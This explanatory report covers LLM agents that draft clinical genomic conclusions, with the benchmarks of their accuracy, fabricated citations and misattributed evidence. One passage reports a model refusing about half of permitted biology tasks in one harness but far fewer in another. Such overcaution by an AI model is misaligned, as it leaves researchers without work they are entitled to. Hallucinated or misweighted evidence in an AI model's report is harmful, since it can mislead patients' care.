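# Reliability and error checking when LLM agents write clinical conclusions from genomic data

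## What happens between a sequenced genome and a clinical conclusion?

Clinical genomic testing examines the DNA of a person or a tumour to diagnose disease, estimate disease risk or choose a treatment. A laboratory compares the DNA with a reference sequence, which is a standard human genome, and looks for differences, called variants. Germline variants are present from conception and mostly inherited from a parent, while somatic variants arise later, as in a tumour. Very few variants of either kind are harmful. One sequenced genome yields 4.1 to 5.0 million variants, of which 40,000 to 250,000 are rare (Mayo Clinic, 2026). Typically, only one or two of them cause a patient's rare inherited disease.

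Finding those one or two variants is slow work for specialists, who need about 80 minutes for a single hard variant, according to Murugan in *Accelerating Variant Interpretation with Large Reasoning Models*. Developers have therefore begun to hand parts of the job to agents. An agent is a language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT) that chooses and runs tools over several steps and uses their results to write an answer. A tool can be a database query, an analysis program or a predictive model, and its result is called the tool output. One such agent is ClinGeX, which Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built from 105 tested procedures and describe in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*.

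Raw sequencing data goes through variant calling, naming, annotation, literature search, classification and matching to the patient, and the results go into a written report that a laboratory specialist signs. Agents now take part in every step before the signature, and an error at any step can end up in the report.

### Reads and variant calling

Sequencing machines produce millions of short stretches of sequence, called reads, and software aligns each read to the place in the reference genome where it fits best. The reads that overlap at a given position form a pileup. Where some of them differ from the reference, a program called a variant caller lists a candidate variant, along with the depth, which is the number of reads covering the position, and the variant allele frequency, which is the share of those reads that show the change.

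A germline variant on one of the two copies of a chromosome shows up in about half the reads. A somatic variant can show up in far fewer, because a tumour sample also contains healthy cells, and at a few per cent of reads it is hard to tell from machine error. Laboratories often apply fixed cut-offs. Chin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *AVA*, give the example of requiring a variant to appear in more than 10% of reads, at a position covered by more than 20 reads. Near the cut-off, a specialist examines the pileup read by read in a genome browser.

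AVA gives that inspection to an agent. Each doubtful variant goes to a separate sub-agent, which receives the position and the base change and runs a program that extracts the features a specialist would look at. If those features are not enough to decide, the sub-agent can write and run more code. In one case, only four reads supported the variant and all four came from the same DNA strand, a possible sign of an artefact. The agent wrote a script to look for other mismatches nearby, which would have meant that the software had misplaced the reads. It found none and correctly accepted the variant, which a cut-off would have rejected. On 300 borderline variants from a public reference set, AVA running the model GLM 5.3 Flash was right 92.7% of the time, against 81.0% for the best possible cut-off. A conventional statistical filter reached 92.0%, but the comparison favours that filter because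 it had helped to produce the reference labels.

### One variant, many names

Most other agents start with a variant that variant-calling software has already listed, and must first establish its name. Baylor Genetics' *Variant Classification* requires the genome build (the version of the reference), chromosome, coordinate and base change to identify a variant. The build matters because the same base usually has different coordinates in the older build, GRCh37, and in GRCh38.

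Clinicians and papers seldom use coordinates. They name a variant by its place in a gene, under rules that the Human Genome Variation Society (HGVS) maintains. An HGVS name starts with a letter for the kind of sequence: "g." for the genome, "c." for the coding DNA, "p." for the protein. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a well-known cystic fibrosis variant, c.1521_1523delCTT, which removes three bases. The same variant is called p.Phe508del at the protein level, where the amino acid phenylalanine is lost at position 508. Coding positions count from the first base of the start signal along a particular transcript, one of the RNA versions that a cell can make from the gene, so the same DNA change can have different numbers on different transcripts. VCF, the file format in which callers write their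 results, supports only genomic sequences (*HGVS Nomenclature 2024*, 2025), so a person or program has to translate the variant's name before anyone can look it up in a paper. Another identifier, the rsID, is a catalogue number that marks a position and may cover more than one base change there.

Older papers also use different numbering conventions. Murugan's slides show a variant in LDLR, a gene for inherited high cholesterol, whose current name is c.1444G>C, p.Asp482His. A paper from the late 1990s lists it as D461H, with the base change at 1443. The older protein numbering starts after the 21-amino-acid signal segment that the cell cuts off to make the mature protein, so position 482 becomes 461. In Murugan's test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out, but the smaller o4-mini did not. Claude Sonnet 4 listed D461H as an alias but still reported that the variant was not in the paper.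 All four models are now old, but the literature still contains many papers like this one.

The usual remedy is to let a conversion program produce the names. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (Saadat and Fellay, 2026) describes AcmGENTIC, a pipeline that takes a coordinate and a base change and collects the equivalent names from two such programs, VariantValidator and Ensembl VEP. This helps only partly. Saadat and Fellay began with 529 pairs of a variant and a paper that expert curators had cited for it, but had to drop 63 because the names would not convert cleanly. Two models from 2024 and 2025, gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini, failed to find the variant in 26% to 30% of the remaining papers.

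### Annotation and the databases

Once the variant has a name, annotation attaches facts to it: the gene, the effect on the protein, how common the variant is, what prediction programs make of it, and whether anybody has classified it before. An agent does this by sending queries to databases and reading the records that come back. Five of them recur throughout the literature on such agents:

- gnomAD holds the frequencies of variants in large sequenced populations, broken down by ancestry. It serves mainly to rule variants out, since a variant that many people carry cannot be the cause of a rare, severe disease. A high frequency there is often enough for a benign classification without any other evidence, according to gnomAD (2023).
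- ClinVar holds classifications that laboratories and others submit, each for a stated condition. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, counted over 4 million unique variants in January 2026. For 78% of them a single laboratory had submitted the only entry, so no second opinion exists.
- ClinGen is a consortium whose expert panels classify variants and publish the criteria they applied with a written rationale; Saadat and Fellay downloaded 11,527 of these. It also grades how good the evidence is that a gene causes a disease at all.
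- CIViC covers cancer. Its basic unit is the evidence item, a curated finding from one study, for instance that a variant makes a tumour sensitive to a drug. Assertions summarise many such items for one cancer.
- OncoKB, which Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center runs, also covers cancer, and grades variants by their effect on the tumour and by the strength of the evidence linking them to treatments.

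Richards and colleagues warn that population databases include disease-causing variants and people who are not healthy, and that disease databases often contain wrong classifications, some copied from peer-reviewed papers.

Prediction programs estimate whether a change is likely to damage the protein, mostly from how well evolution has preserved that position. In 2015 Richards and colleagues reported that most programs for missense variants (changes of a single amino acid) were 65% to 80% accurate on known disease variants and tended to call too many changes damaging. Many programs share the same inputs, so agreement among five of them is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

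### Literature search

Papers often contain evidence that databases lack, such as experiments on the altered protein, families in which the variant is inherited along with the disease, and counts of patients who carry it. AcmGENTIC shows how an agent can collect the experiments. It sends the rsID to LitVar2, a search service that returns papers mentioning the variant, and fetches their abstracts. A language model discards papers that do not appear to test variants in a laboratory. The pipeline downloads the rest, and the model searches each one for the variant under any of its names. It then extracts the type of experiment, the result, the controls and the paper's conclusion, and combines the findings across papers. If the model cannot establish that a paper concerns the right variant, it abstains by returning "not clear", because Saadat and Fellay considered evidence from the wrong variant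 more dangerous than no answer.

Research groups publish on the same families repeatedly, so one patient who appears in three papers can be counted as three. Richards and colleagues suggest treating overlapping authors or institutions as the first clue that papers describe the same patient.

### Classification: the ACMG/AMP criteria

For germline variants, laboratories weigh all this evidence by the ACMG/AMP criteria, which the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published in 2015 (Richards et al.). Laboratories then assign each variant to one of five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certainty, a threshold that Richards and colleagues called arbitrary. A variant is of uncertain significance (a VUS) when the evidence supports neither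 a pathogenic nor a benign classification, or supports both.

There are 28 criteria, each with a code. P codes count toward pathogenic and B codes toward benign, and the next letters give the usual strength. The ones that matter most for what follows are:

- PM2: the variant is absent from population databases, or extremely rare there.
- PP3: prediction programs agree that the change is damaging.
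- PS3: well-established laboratory experiments show that the variant damages the gene or its product.
- PVS1: the variant should destroy the gene's product altogether, in a gene where that is known to cause the disease.

PVS1 counts as very strong evidence, PS codes as strong, PM codes as moderate, and PP codes as supporting. A specialist can raise or lower a criterion's strength when the evidence is better or worse than usual, and then adds the new strength to the code. The 2015 guideline lists the combinations of criteria that lead to each classification. For example, one strong criterion with one or two moderate ones gives likely pathogenic, and two strong ones give pathogenic.

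The group considered a point system, which most of the laboratory people it polled wanted, but decided against it because it thought fixed points implied a precision the science did not yet support. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (Tavtigian et al., 2020) later showed that the group's rules for combining evidence were already close to a point system. Supporting evidence that a variant is pathogenic is worth 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8. Evidence that a variant is benign gets the same points with a minus sign.

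The points are logarithms of odds, so adding points multiplies the odds. Laner (2026) reproduces a version in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* in which very strong evidence multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 350, strong by 18.7, moderate by 4.33 and supporting by 2.08. Each figure is the square root of the one before, so each point multiplies the odds by 2.08. The calculation assumes a starting probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so a variant with *n* points has odds of 2.08 to the power *n*, divided by 9. The table below shows the cut-offs used in *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of infertile men, with probabilities calculated from the formula.

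| Total points | Class | Probability that the variant is pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | Above 99% |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 90% to 99% |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance | 10% to 81% |
| −1 to −6 | Likely benign | 5% to 0.1% |
| −7 or less | Benign | Below 0.1% |

These percentages are only as accurate as the points used to calculate them. They are also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so counting one fact under two codes seriously distorts them.

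Version 4.0 of the guideline, which builds in the points, has been in preparation for years. ClinGen labels it a draft that is not for clinical use, and its *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) records the launch of a third pilot phase on 14 July 2026. The 2015 guideline therefore remains in force, and in practice laboratories read it together with later advice on individual criteria. For example, *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion* (2020) covers laboratory experiments, and *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) sets out when a prediction may count as more than "supporting" evidence. The United Kingdom's national guideline (ACGS, 2024) builds on the same criteria.

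The draft keeps the five classes but changes the threshold between likely benign and benign. In Laner's slides, likely benign is −1 to −3 and benign is −4 or less, so a variant at −5, which is likely benign today, would be benign under the draft. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot that collected about 26 classifications for each of 30 variants. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, uncertain or on the benign side. However, the organisers gave every participant the same evidence, so the pilot did not test evidence gathering, which is the main task agents are used for.

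### The match to the patient or the tumour

Classification concerns the variant in general. Judging whether the variant explains a particular patient's illness is a separate step, which Laner calls interpretation and which the ACMG/AMP criteria do not cover. Even an undoubtedly pathogenic variant may not explain the illness, for instance when the disease requires two damaged copies of the gene and the patient has one. For interpretation, an agent converts the symptoms in the clinical notes into standard terms and compares them with those physicians have seen in other people with the same gene disorder.

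The grading of somatic variants already takes the tumour type into account. A 2017 joint guideline from the Association for Molecular Pathology and two other US professional bodies sorts these variants into four tiers: tier I for strong clinical significance, such as an approved drug for that variant in that cancer; tier II for potential significance; tier III for unknown significance; and tier IV for benign or likely benign variants. A separate 2022 standard grades how likely a variant is to drive cancer.

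*CIViC MCP* (Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a tool call. A user asks what the variant EZH2 Y646F means in follicular lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The model passes the variant and disease to a tool, which matches them to CIViC's preferred spellings and runs a query that the developers wrote in advance. The tool returns structured records with links to the sources, and the model writes its summary from those records. In a test on 100 combinations of variant, cancer and drug, GPT-5 labeled which kinds of clinical significance CIViC's evidence supports. Its overall accuracy was 95% with the tool and 30% without it. Without the tool, it mostly answered that there was no evidence when CIViC held some. The variant in the lymphoma example is a marker of sensitivity to the drug tazemetostat, which the manufacturer has since withdrawn from the market,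 so the evidence in a record can be sound even when the treatment is no longer available.

### Report and sign-out

The agent's last task is to draft the report. Richards and colleagues ask that the report give the variant's HGVS names with the reference sequence used, and that it tie any claim of pathogenicity to a condition and an inheritance pattern, since "pathogenic" means little without a disease. A board-certified specialist then interprets the result and signs the report on behalf of a laboratory that has its own legal duties. Laner's first rule for the specialist is never to adopt a classification uncritically from a database, a paper, a colleague or AI software, and to go back to the underlying evidence. He exempts curated data such as the classifications of ClinGen's expert panels.

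### An invented example

The following case is invented. A woman of 40 whose mother had ovarian cancer takes a genetic test, and the laboratory finds a missense variant in a gene that raises the risk of that cancer. The variant is absent from gnomAD, which earns PM2 at supporting strength, 1 point. A well-calibrated prediction program scores it as damaging, which earns PP3 at moderate strength, 2 points. The total is 3, and the variant is of uncertain significance. By the formula above its probability of being pathogenic is 50%, as uncertain as it gets. (The 2015 guideline lists PM2 as moderate and PP3 as supporting, but the sum comes out the same.)

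Now suppose the agent's draft also falsely claims that a laboratory study found the altered protein stopped working. Applying PS3 at strong strength adds 4 points, which brings the total to 7, makes the variant likely pathogenic, and raises the probability of pathogenicity to 95%. The older rules give the same classification, since one strong and one moderate criterion are enough. Nothing in the draft looks odd, because three kinds of evidence support the same conclusion and the points are added correctly.

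If the variant is reported as uncertain, her doctors would plan her care around her family history, but if it is reported as likely pathogenic, a surgeon may well offer to remove her ovaries. Richards and colleagues expected physicians to act on a pathogenic report and pointed out that it also affects relatives. For example, if the classification is wrong, a sister who doesn't carry the variant may be told she no longer needs check-ups, even though the real cause of the family's cancer is still unknown and she may share it. Mighton and colleagues report that 75% to 95% of the uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassify move toward benign, so it isn't safe to assume that an uncertain variant is probably harmful.

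### Three kinds of error

The false study in the example could have got into the draft in two ways. It may be hallucinated evidence, which is a paper, identifier, number or finding that appears in the model's output but does not exist or was not in its sources. Or the study may be real but about a neighbouring variant, perhaps one whose old-style name looks like that of the woman's variant. That is misattributed evidence, a real finding assigned to the wrong variant, gene, disease or drug. Both are the same kind of error because the evidence for this variant is not there.

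An agent can also misread correct tool output. For example, it might look up the woman's variant in gnomAD with a coordinate from the wrong genome build and get an empty result. That result correctly shows that gnomAD has no such variant at that position. If the agent takes it to mean that her variant is absent from the population, it applies PM2 without evidence.

Misweighed evidence is real, concerns the right variant and is read correctly, but is given the wrong weight. If the study had been a real but crude experiment worth 1 point, the woman's total would have been 4 and her result still uncertain. An agent that counted the experiment as strong evidence would reach 7, the same total as with the false study. People make this error too. Laner's slides include a "likely pathogenic" classification based on two pathogenic criteria and one benign criterion, which together come to 2 points,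 too few for that classification.

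## How often do agents reach the wrong conclusion?

In tests published in 2026, agents gave the wrong answer in a tenth to more than half of cases, depending mostly on how much of the work the testers did beforehand and how strictly they marked the answers. Nearly all the tests measure concordance, which is agreement with an existing classification from experts or a database.

### A named variant and the right papers

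Zheng and colleagues tested ClinGeX on 223 cases from expert-curated databases, in three tasks. For variant classification, the agent chose one of the five ACMG/AMP classes. For gene–disease validity, it used ClinGen's scale, which runs from "definitive" through "limited" to "refuted", to grade the evidence that a gene causes a disease. For clinical actionability, it stated what a variant means for diagnosis or treatment, using the grades of CIViC, OncoKB or PharmGKB (a database of how genes affect the response to drugs).

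The same test was run on five other systems, including OpenAI's general research agent DeepResearch and two biomedical agents, Biomni and TxAgent. The table's last column shows how many ClinGeX reports expert reviewers accepted in full.

| Task | Cases | ClinGeX concordance | Best rival | ClinGeX reports accepted in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant classification | 79 | 89.9% | 49.4% (DeepResearch) | 88.6% |
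| Gene–disease validity | 66 | 53.0% | 35.5% (Biomni) | 66.7% |
| Clinical actionability | 78 | 72.3% | 52.3% (TxAgent) | 67.9% |

The paper's abstract compares ClinGeX's average of 71.7% with 45.7% for "the strongest comparator". That 45.7% is the mean of the three best rival scores, which belong to three different systems, so no single rival averaged that high.

Biomni and TxAgent ran on the same language model as ClinGeX, DeepSeek-V4, so their lower scores must come from the tools and instructions around the model. Zheng and colleagues tested plain DeepSeek-V4 on a separate set of 426 questions, not on the 223 cases. Two other language models graded the answers to those questions and could give partial marks. ClinGeX scored 83.2% and the plain model 72.2%, a much smaller gap than the one between ClinGeX and the other two agents on the 223 cases.

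The databases released or substantially updated all 223 records after October 2025, later than the training cutoff of every model in the test. The models therefore can't have memorised the current records, but their training data may include earlier versions of the updated ones with the same classifications.

The test was easier than laboratory work in one important respect, because every system received the full text of the papers behind the reference answer and did not have to search for evidence. In one case, the agent had to classify the variant c.79+7A>G in PTEN, a gene linked to inherited tumours. It received a single paper, which reported that the variant has no effect on splicing (the step that cuts and joins RNA before the cell makes protein). The expert panel had applied one criterion, BS3, the benign counterpart of PS3, and classified the variant as likely benign. An agent that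 read the paper correctly had almost nothing left to decide. In laboratory work, it would first have to find that paper and then find the variant in it, which older models often failed to do in the AcmGENTIC test.

An agent can also reach the correct class for incomplete or partly wrong reasons. ClinGeX found 82.3% of the criteria that the expert panels had applied and gave 84.8% of those the right strength, so it got both right for about 70% of the panels' criteria. It still got 89.9% of the classes right because each class covers a range of points, and a missed or misweighed criterion often leaves the total within that range.

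### Expert review of the reports

Nine clinicians read 669 reports without knowing which system had written each one. Every case had one report each from ClinGeX, DeepResearch and Biomni. The clinicians accepted 74.9% of the ClinGeX reports in full. Depending on the task, they accepted in full 23% to 41% of the DeepResearch reports and 18% to 44% of the Biomni reports. Only one clinician reviewed each case, so the results don't show how often a second would have disagreed.

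In three ratings that bear directly on safety, reviewers judged whether the report contained fabricated or unsupported information, whether the cited papers existed and supported the claims, and whether the report's errors could plausibly mislead a clinical decision. Zheng and colleagues published these ratings as a bar chart, without numbers. ClinGeX did better than both rivals on all three ratings for variant classification and gene–disease validity. On clinical actionability, the three systems were about equal on fabrication and citation accuracy, and the paper does not report a clear advantage for ClinGeX on clinical risk. ClinGeX's procedures evidently improved how it weighed evidence about drugs and diagnoses, but there is no sign that they reduced fabrication on this task, possibly because all three systems had access to the papers.

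The review also shows that a concordance score alone can miss many faulty reports. DeepResearch chose the right class for 39 of the 79 variants, but the reviewers fully accepted only 26 of its reports, so at least 13 reports had the right class but also had faults that a clinician noticed.

### Starting from sequencing data

In July 2026 the company LatchBio published *VariantBench* (Bhowmick, Rahmatpour and colleagues), a test that starts much earlier in the process. It gives the agent data files and a question and lets it choose the method. Of the 118 tasks, 48 concern finding variants and checking data quality, 40 concern the statistics of whole populations, and 30 concern personal and clinical genomics. Only six ask for a diagnosis or a judgement of pathogenicity, so the overall score mainly measures the analysis that comes before a clinical conclusion.

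They ran 26 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that gives the model its tools, file access and instructions) three times on each task, for a total of 9,204 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness and Claude Opus 4.8 in the Pi harness tied for the best pass rate, 42.1%, with a margin of error from 34% to 50%.

Most failures were repeatable. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved 38 tasks on every attempt, failed 59 on every attempt, and gave mixed results on only 21. Rerunning the agent and comparing its answers would therefore have exposed only a minority of its errors.

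Missing software doesn't explain the failures either. When Bhowmick and colleagues replaced an environment of about 170 software packages with a minimal one, the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 stayed about the same (43.8% against 42.1%). By their analysis, agents run standard pipelines competently but don't examine the data closely enough to notice when those pipelines are wrong. In one task, two variants lie on the same copy of a chromosome, within the three bases that specify a single amino acid. Routine software annotates each variant separately and gets the protein change wrong, so the agent has to notice the error and redo the annotation.

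Repetitive DNA was especially hard. Sequences such as LINE and Alu elements have so many similar copies in the genome that software easily places a read at the wrong one. Across all combinations, agents passed 1.3% of attempts at a task on a LINE element and 17.9% at one on an Alu element. Tasks with data from Oxford Nanopore machines, which produce long reads, had an average pass rate of 15.3%, against 39.9% for the more common Illumina data. Only Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on a task about long reads in stretches rich in the base G, although the transcripts show that models recognized the issue. *GeneBench Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), a set of 129 problems in genetics and statistics, found the same gap between noticing an issue and acting on it. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of those problems and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16.0%.

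LatchBio also tested agents on a real treatment decision. A patient with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, had received a personal vaccine against neoantigens, which are altered proteins on tumour cells that the immune system can recognise. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had to work out which genes to target from the tumour's sequencing data. Runs that began with the early stages of the analysis often ran out of memory or time, according to the announcement of LatchBio's *VariantBench*. In the later stages, both agents set up a plausible analysis but missed several genes that the patient's team had chosen for clinical use. For example, they set too strict a cut-off for allele frequency and dropped a variant in the gene MAP2 because the variant caller had tagged it. However, the team's list is only one defensible choice, and one patient's recovery can't show which of the targets mattered.

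All of these models have successors, which probably do better. On 5 November 2026, Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), which ranks models on a different set of bioinformatics investigations, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 81.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 79.6%. The tasks are too different to compare these figures with the 42.1%. Bhowmick and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.5 to build their test, and they suspect that some tasks target weaknesses specific to that model.

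Some newer models also fail by declining to answer. In LatchBio's *When It Answers, Fable 5.1 Is Strong*, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on one biology test in the Pi harness but 16.8% in Claude Code. It never refused genomic tasks that needed no interpretation, such as counting differences from a reference. Useful abstention would reflect weak evidence, but here the refusal rate changed with the harness while the evidence stayed the same.

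### Searching a patient's candidate genes

*AIVARI Agent*, a 2026 conference abstract by Kang, Kim and colleagues, describes an agent that decides which of a patient's candidate findings belong in the report. The agent considers hypotheses, each pairing a gene with a disease the gene might explain. The 300 clinical test cases produced 6,460 hypotheses, about 22 per patient.

The abstract reports a group sensitivity of 0.905 and a row precision of 0.351, but it doesn't define these measures or name the language model. Sensitivity usually means the share of real findings that a test catches, and precision means the share of its positive results that are correct. A "row" is presumably one hypothesis, and a "group" all the hypotheses for one gene or one patient. If so, the agent missed about one in ten groups that contained something to report, and about two in three of the hypotheses it flagged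 were false alarms.

Those figures would suit a first pass before a specialist's review. The specialist would check three flagged hypotheses for each correct one and could set most of the others aside, since the agent was correct on 93.3% of the groups it cleared. If the flagged hypotheses went straight into reports, however, two out of three reported findings would be wrong. On 235 of the cases, Kang and colleagues found that the agent's sensitivity was 33 percentage points higher than that of a pipeline already in use.

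### Why the figures differ

AVA also works from raw data and was right about more than nine in ten doubtful variants, so raw data alone doesn't make a test hard. But AVA answers one narrow question with two possible answers, and its instructions specify which features to look at. Chin and colleagues found that a single pass of the language model, without tools or code, already achieved much of the improvement over fixed cut-offs. In LatchBio VariantBench, by contrast, the agent has to decide for itself what to inspect.

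Measured error rates also depend heavily on how answers are marked. On clinical actionability, ClinGeX matched the reference grade in 72.3% of the 65 cases that had one, but only 57.7% of its 78 answers were right in every part, such as the exact drugs or the direction of the effect. When Zheng and colleagues later tested clinicians and required every ACMG/AMP criterion as well as the right class, specialists using ClinGeX succeeded in 51.1% of cases. In LatchBio VariantBench, one wrong field likewise fails the whole task.

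Other tests are far more lenient. *aiDIVA* (Boceck, Laugwitz and colleagues, 2026) counts a success whenever the variant that causes the patient's disease is among the top three candidates. The system combines statistical models with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and met that standard in 97.4% of cases with variants already listed in databases.

If an agent can search ClinVar and the reference answers come from ClinVar, the agent can score well by copying. GPT-5's large gain from querying CIViC, for instance, came on questions about what CIViC contains. Copying a sound expert classification is reasonable in practice, but a score earned that way doesn't measure how the agent will handle a variant that nobody has classified.

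aiDIVA gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. One of its components awards points to variants that ClinVar or HGMD, another catalogue of disease variants, lists as pathogenic. That component ranked the right variant first in about 90% of cases, and Boceck and colleagues expect such a result only for variants already in a database. They also tried the whole system on 1,014 later cases whose variants had been in neither database when they trained it. It missed the top three in 6.7% of these, compared with 2.6% of the cases with listed variants.

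To guard against copying, Zheng and colleagues barred every system from the five source databases and had a language model search the logs for leaked answers. The main text of their paper reports that no run obtained a leaked answer, but the supplement lists 21 runs that did, all by ClinGeX's rivals. The highest rate was 5.1%, for Biomni on variant classification. These leaks could only have helped the rivals, so they don't explain ClinGeX's lead, though the language model may have missed others.

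### When the reference is wrong

A concordance score counts every disagreement with the reference as an error, even when the reference is wrong. One clinician used ClinGeX while assessing the variant p.Arg611Cys in the gene LRP6, for which a ClinVar entry cited an affected family as evidence. ClinGeX found that the family carried a different variant, p.Tyr418His. An agent that rejected that evidence could have scored lower on a test that used the ClinVar entry as the reference.

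The reference may also be out of date. In *Large language models for tumor genomic interpretation*, Yu, Darmofal and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 judge variants of uncertain significance in KEAP1, a gene that is often altered in lung cancer. Patients whose variants the model called cancer-driving had worse survival than patients whose variants it called benign. All of those answers would count as errors against a reference of "uncertain", yet the difference in survival suggests that some were right, though not which ones. On variants with an OncoKB label, GPT-5 did worse than AlphaMissense, a specialised prediction program (0.80 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect). A disagreement with the reference is therefore a reason to look at the evidence again, but the model may well be wrong.

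Sometimes two answers are both defensible. Reviewers fully accepted 44 of ClinGeX's reports on gene–disease validity, but only 35 of its grades matched ClinGen's, so they accepted at least nine reports that were scored as wrong. They may have thought a neighbouring grade was reasonable, or they may have missed the difference.

### Which errors harm patients

Exact matching counts all errors equally, so calling a "likely pathogenic" variant "pathogenic" is scored the same as calling a benign variant "pathogenic". DeepResearch and Biomni both made the first error on a variant in PIK3CD, an immune-system gene. Both were marked wrong, although doctors usually act on pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants in the same way.

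ClinGeX misclassified 8 of its 79 variants. One error was a complete reversal between the pathogenic and benign sides. The paper reports that ClinGeX identified every pathogenic variant, so this must have been a benign variant that it called pathogenic. The other seven errors may have been trivial, or as serious as the false "likely pathogenic" result in the invented case. The paper's 1.3% rate of "significant errors" includes only complete reversals, and its sensitivity and specificity exclude the 17 uncertain variants. Calling an uncertain variant "likely pathogenic" would therefore lower the concordance score slightly but not change the other three figures.

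Systems with equal average scores can also fail on different kinds of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Pi tied for the best score in LatchBio VariantBench, at 42.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 67% of attempts on the diagnosis and pathogenicity tasks but 27% on the cancer tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33% and 67%. These figures are rough because each group has only five or six tasks, but a laboratory that tests for inherited disease would learn more from them than from the average.

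Small tests are also poor at detecting rare errors. ClinGeX missed none of the 34 pathogenic variants in its test, but an agent that misses one in twelve would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

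## Why do agents cite evidence that does not exist or concerns another variant?

Anyone who looks up a false piece of evidence in an agent's draft will find one of four things:

- The paper or identifier does not exist.
- The identifier exists but belongs to something else.
- The paper exists but does not contain the claim.
- The paper contains the finding, but for a different variant.

A reviewer can catch an invented paper with a quick search. Noticing that a cited finding concerns the wrong variant takes much longer, because the reviewer has to read the paper's methods and figures and may need to know how the gene's numbering has changed.

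These errors have related causes. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* explains that training teaches a language model to predict sequences of words. A model therefore learns a phrase that occurs in thousands of papers far better than a number that occurs in two. If it hasn't learned the number, it will often produce one anyway, because similar text normally has a number there.

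### Invented papers

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) counted the references that models invented on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. The study was not about genomics, but the models had the same task as an agent that supports a claim from memory. On 10 March 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten recent references on each of ten topics. They switched off web search and told the models not to fabricate anything. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced which reference, then looked up all 300.

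One study found that 85 of the references generated by three models (28.3%) matched no real publication. Another 80 were real but had errors, such as a wrong author or year. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The rate also depended heavily on the topic: Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull, but nine out of ten on two other topics. A laboratory that tested a model on only one familiar topic could therefore easily misjudge how often it fabricates references.

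Missing identifiers were a partial warning sign. About 54% of the fabricated references had no DOI or PubMed number, compared with 26% of the other references. But all eight of DeepSeek-V3's fabricated references had an identifier, and three fabricated references in the whole set had a working identifier.

Agents can usually search, so these rates mainly indicate what to expect when an agent skips the search or finds nothing. But access to search does not always prevent fabricated citations. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, from October 2026, found that every chat tool it tested except OpenEvidence returned citations that do not exist. The tools that did so included Perplexity, which is built around web search.

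Many false references are close to real ones. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, a 2025 test of a system that suggests cancer treatments, put citations with slightly wrong titles in a separate category. One of them had the right first author, journal and subject (enhancers in melanoma cells), but its title ended in words that are not in the real one. The model had evidently learned roughly what the paper was about and made up the rest of the title.

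An agent can also pick up a fake reference from a real paper. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* describes an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, which covered nearly 2.5 million papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 papers cited a publication that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

### Codes recalled from memory

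Programs that match a patient's symptoms to genes usually take the symptoms as codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 terms. The code for a seizure is HP:0001250, and for ataxia, or poor coordination, it is HP:0001251.

Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, showed GPT-4o 27 images of patients with rare diseases and asked for the most obvious HPO terms with their codes. Of the 117 terms GPT-4o produced, 67 (57.3%) had the wrong code and 40 (34.2%) were fabricated, meaning the researchers could not find them on the HPO website. The two groups probably overlap, because the same counts for one of the other models add up to more than its total, so the two percentages can't be added together.

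The names were much more useful than the codes. Junior physicians who received GPT-4o's terms described 67.4% of the images correctly, compared with 20.4% for those who only searched the vocabulary by hand. Zhong and colleagues argue that wrong codes do little harm if the name is right, and that a matching program will fail to recognise a fabricated term. This is plausible when a person types the name into a search box, as the physicians did, but an agent may pass only the code to the next tool. One wrong digit can then change the code for seizure into the code for ataxia, which the tool will accept because it is valid.

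In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) investigated why models give the wrong code for a term. They gave GPT-4o the exact name of each of 18,988 HPO terms and asked for its code. GPT-4o was right 8.8% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B was right 9.3% of the time. The best predictor of success was how often people had used the term or its code. On average, a term's name appears in about 31,000 papers in the PubMed Central archive, while its code appears in about one. About 40% of the terms had never been used to describe a disease in the HPO's own records, and for these the models found the right code only 0.3% of the time.

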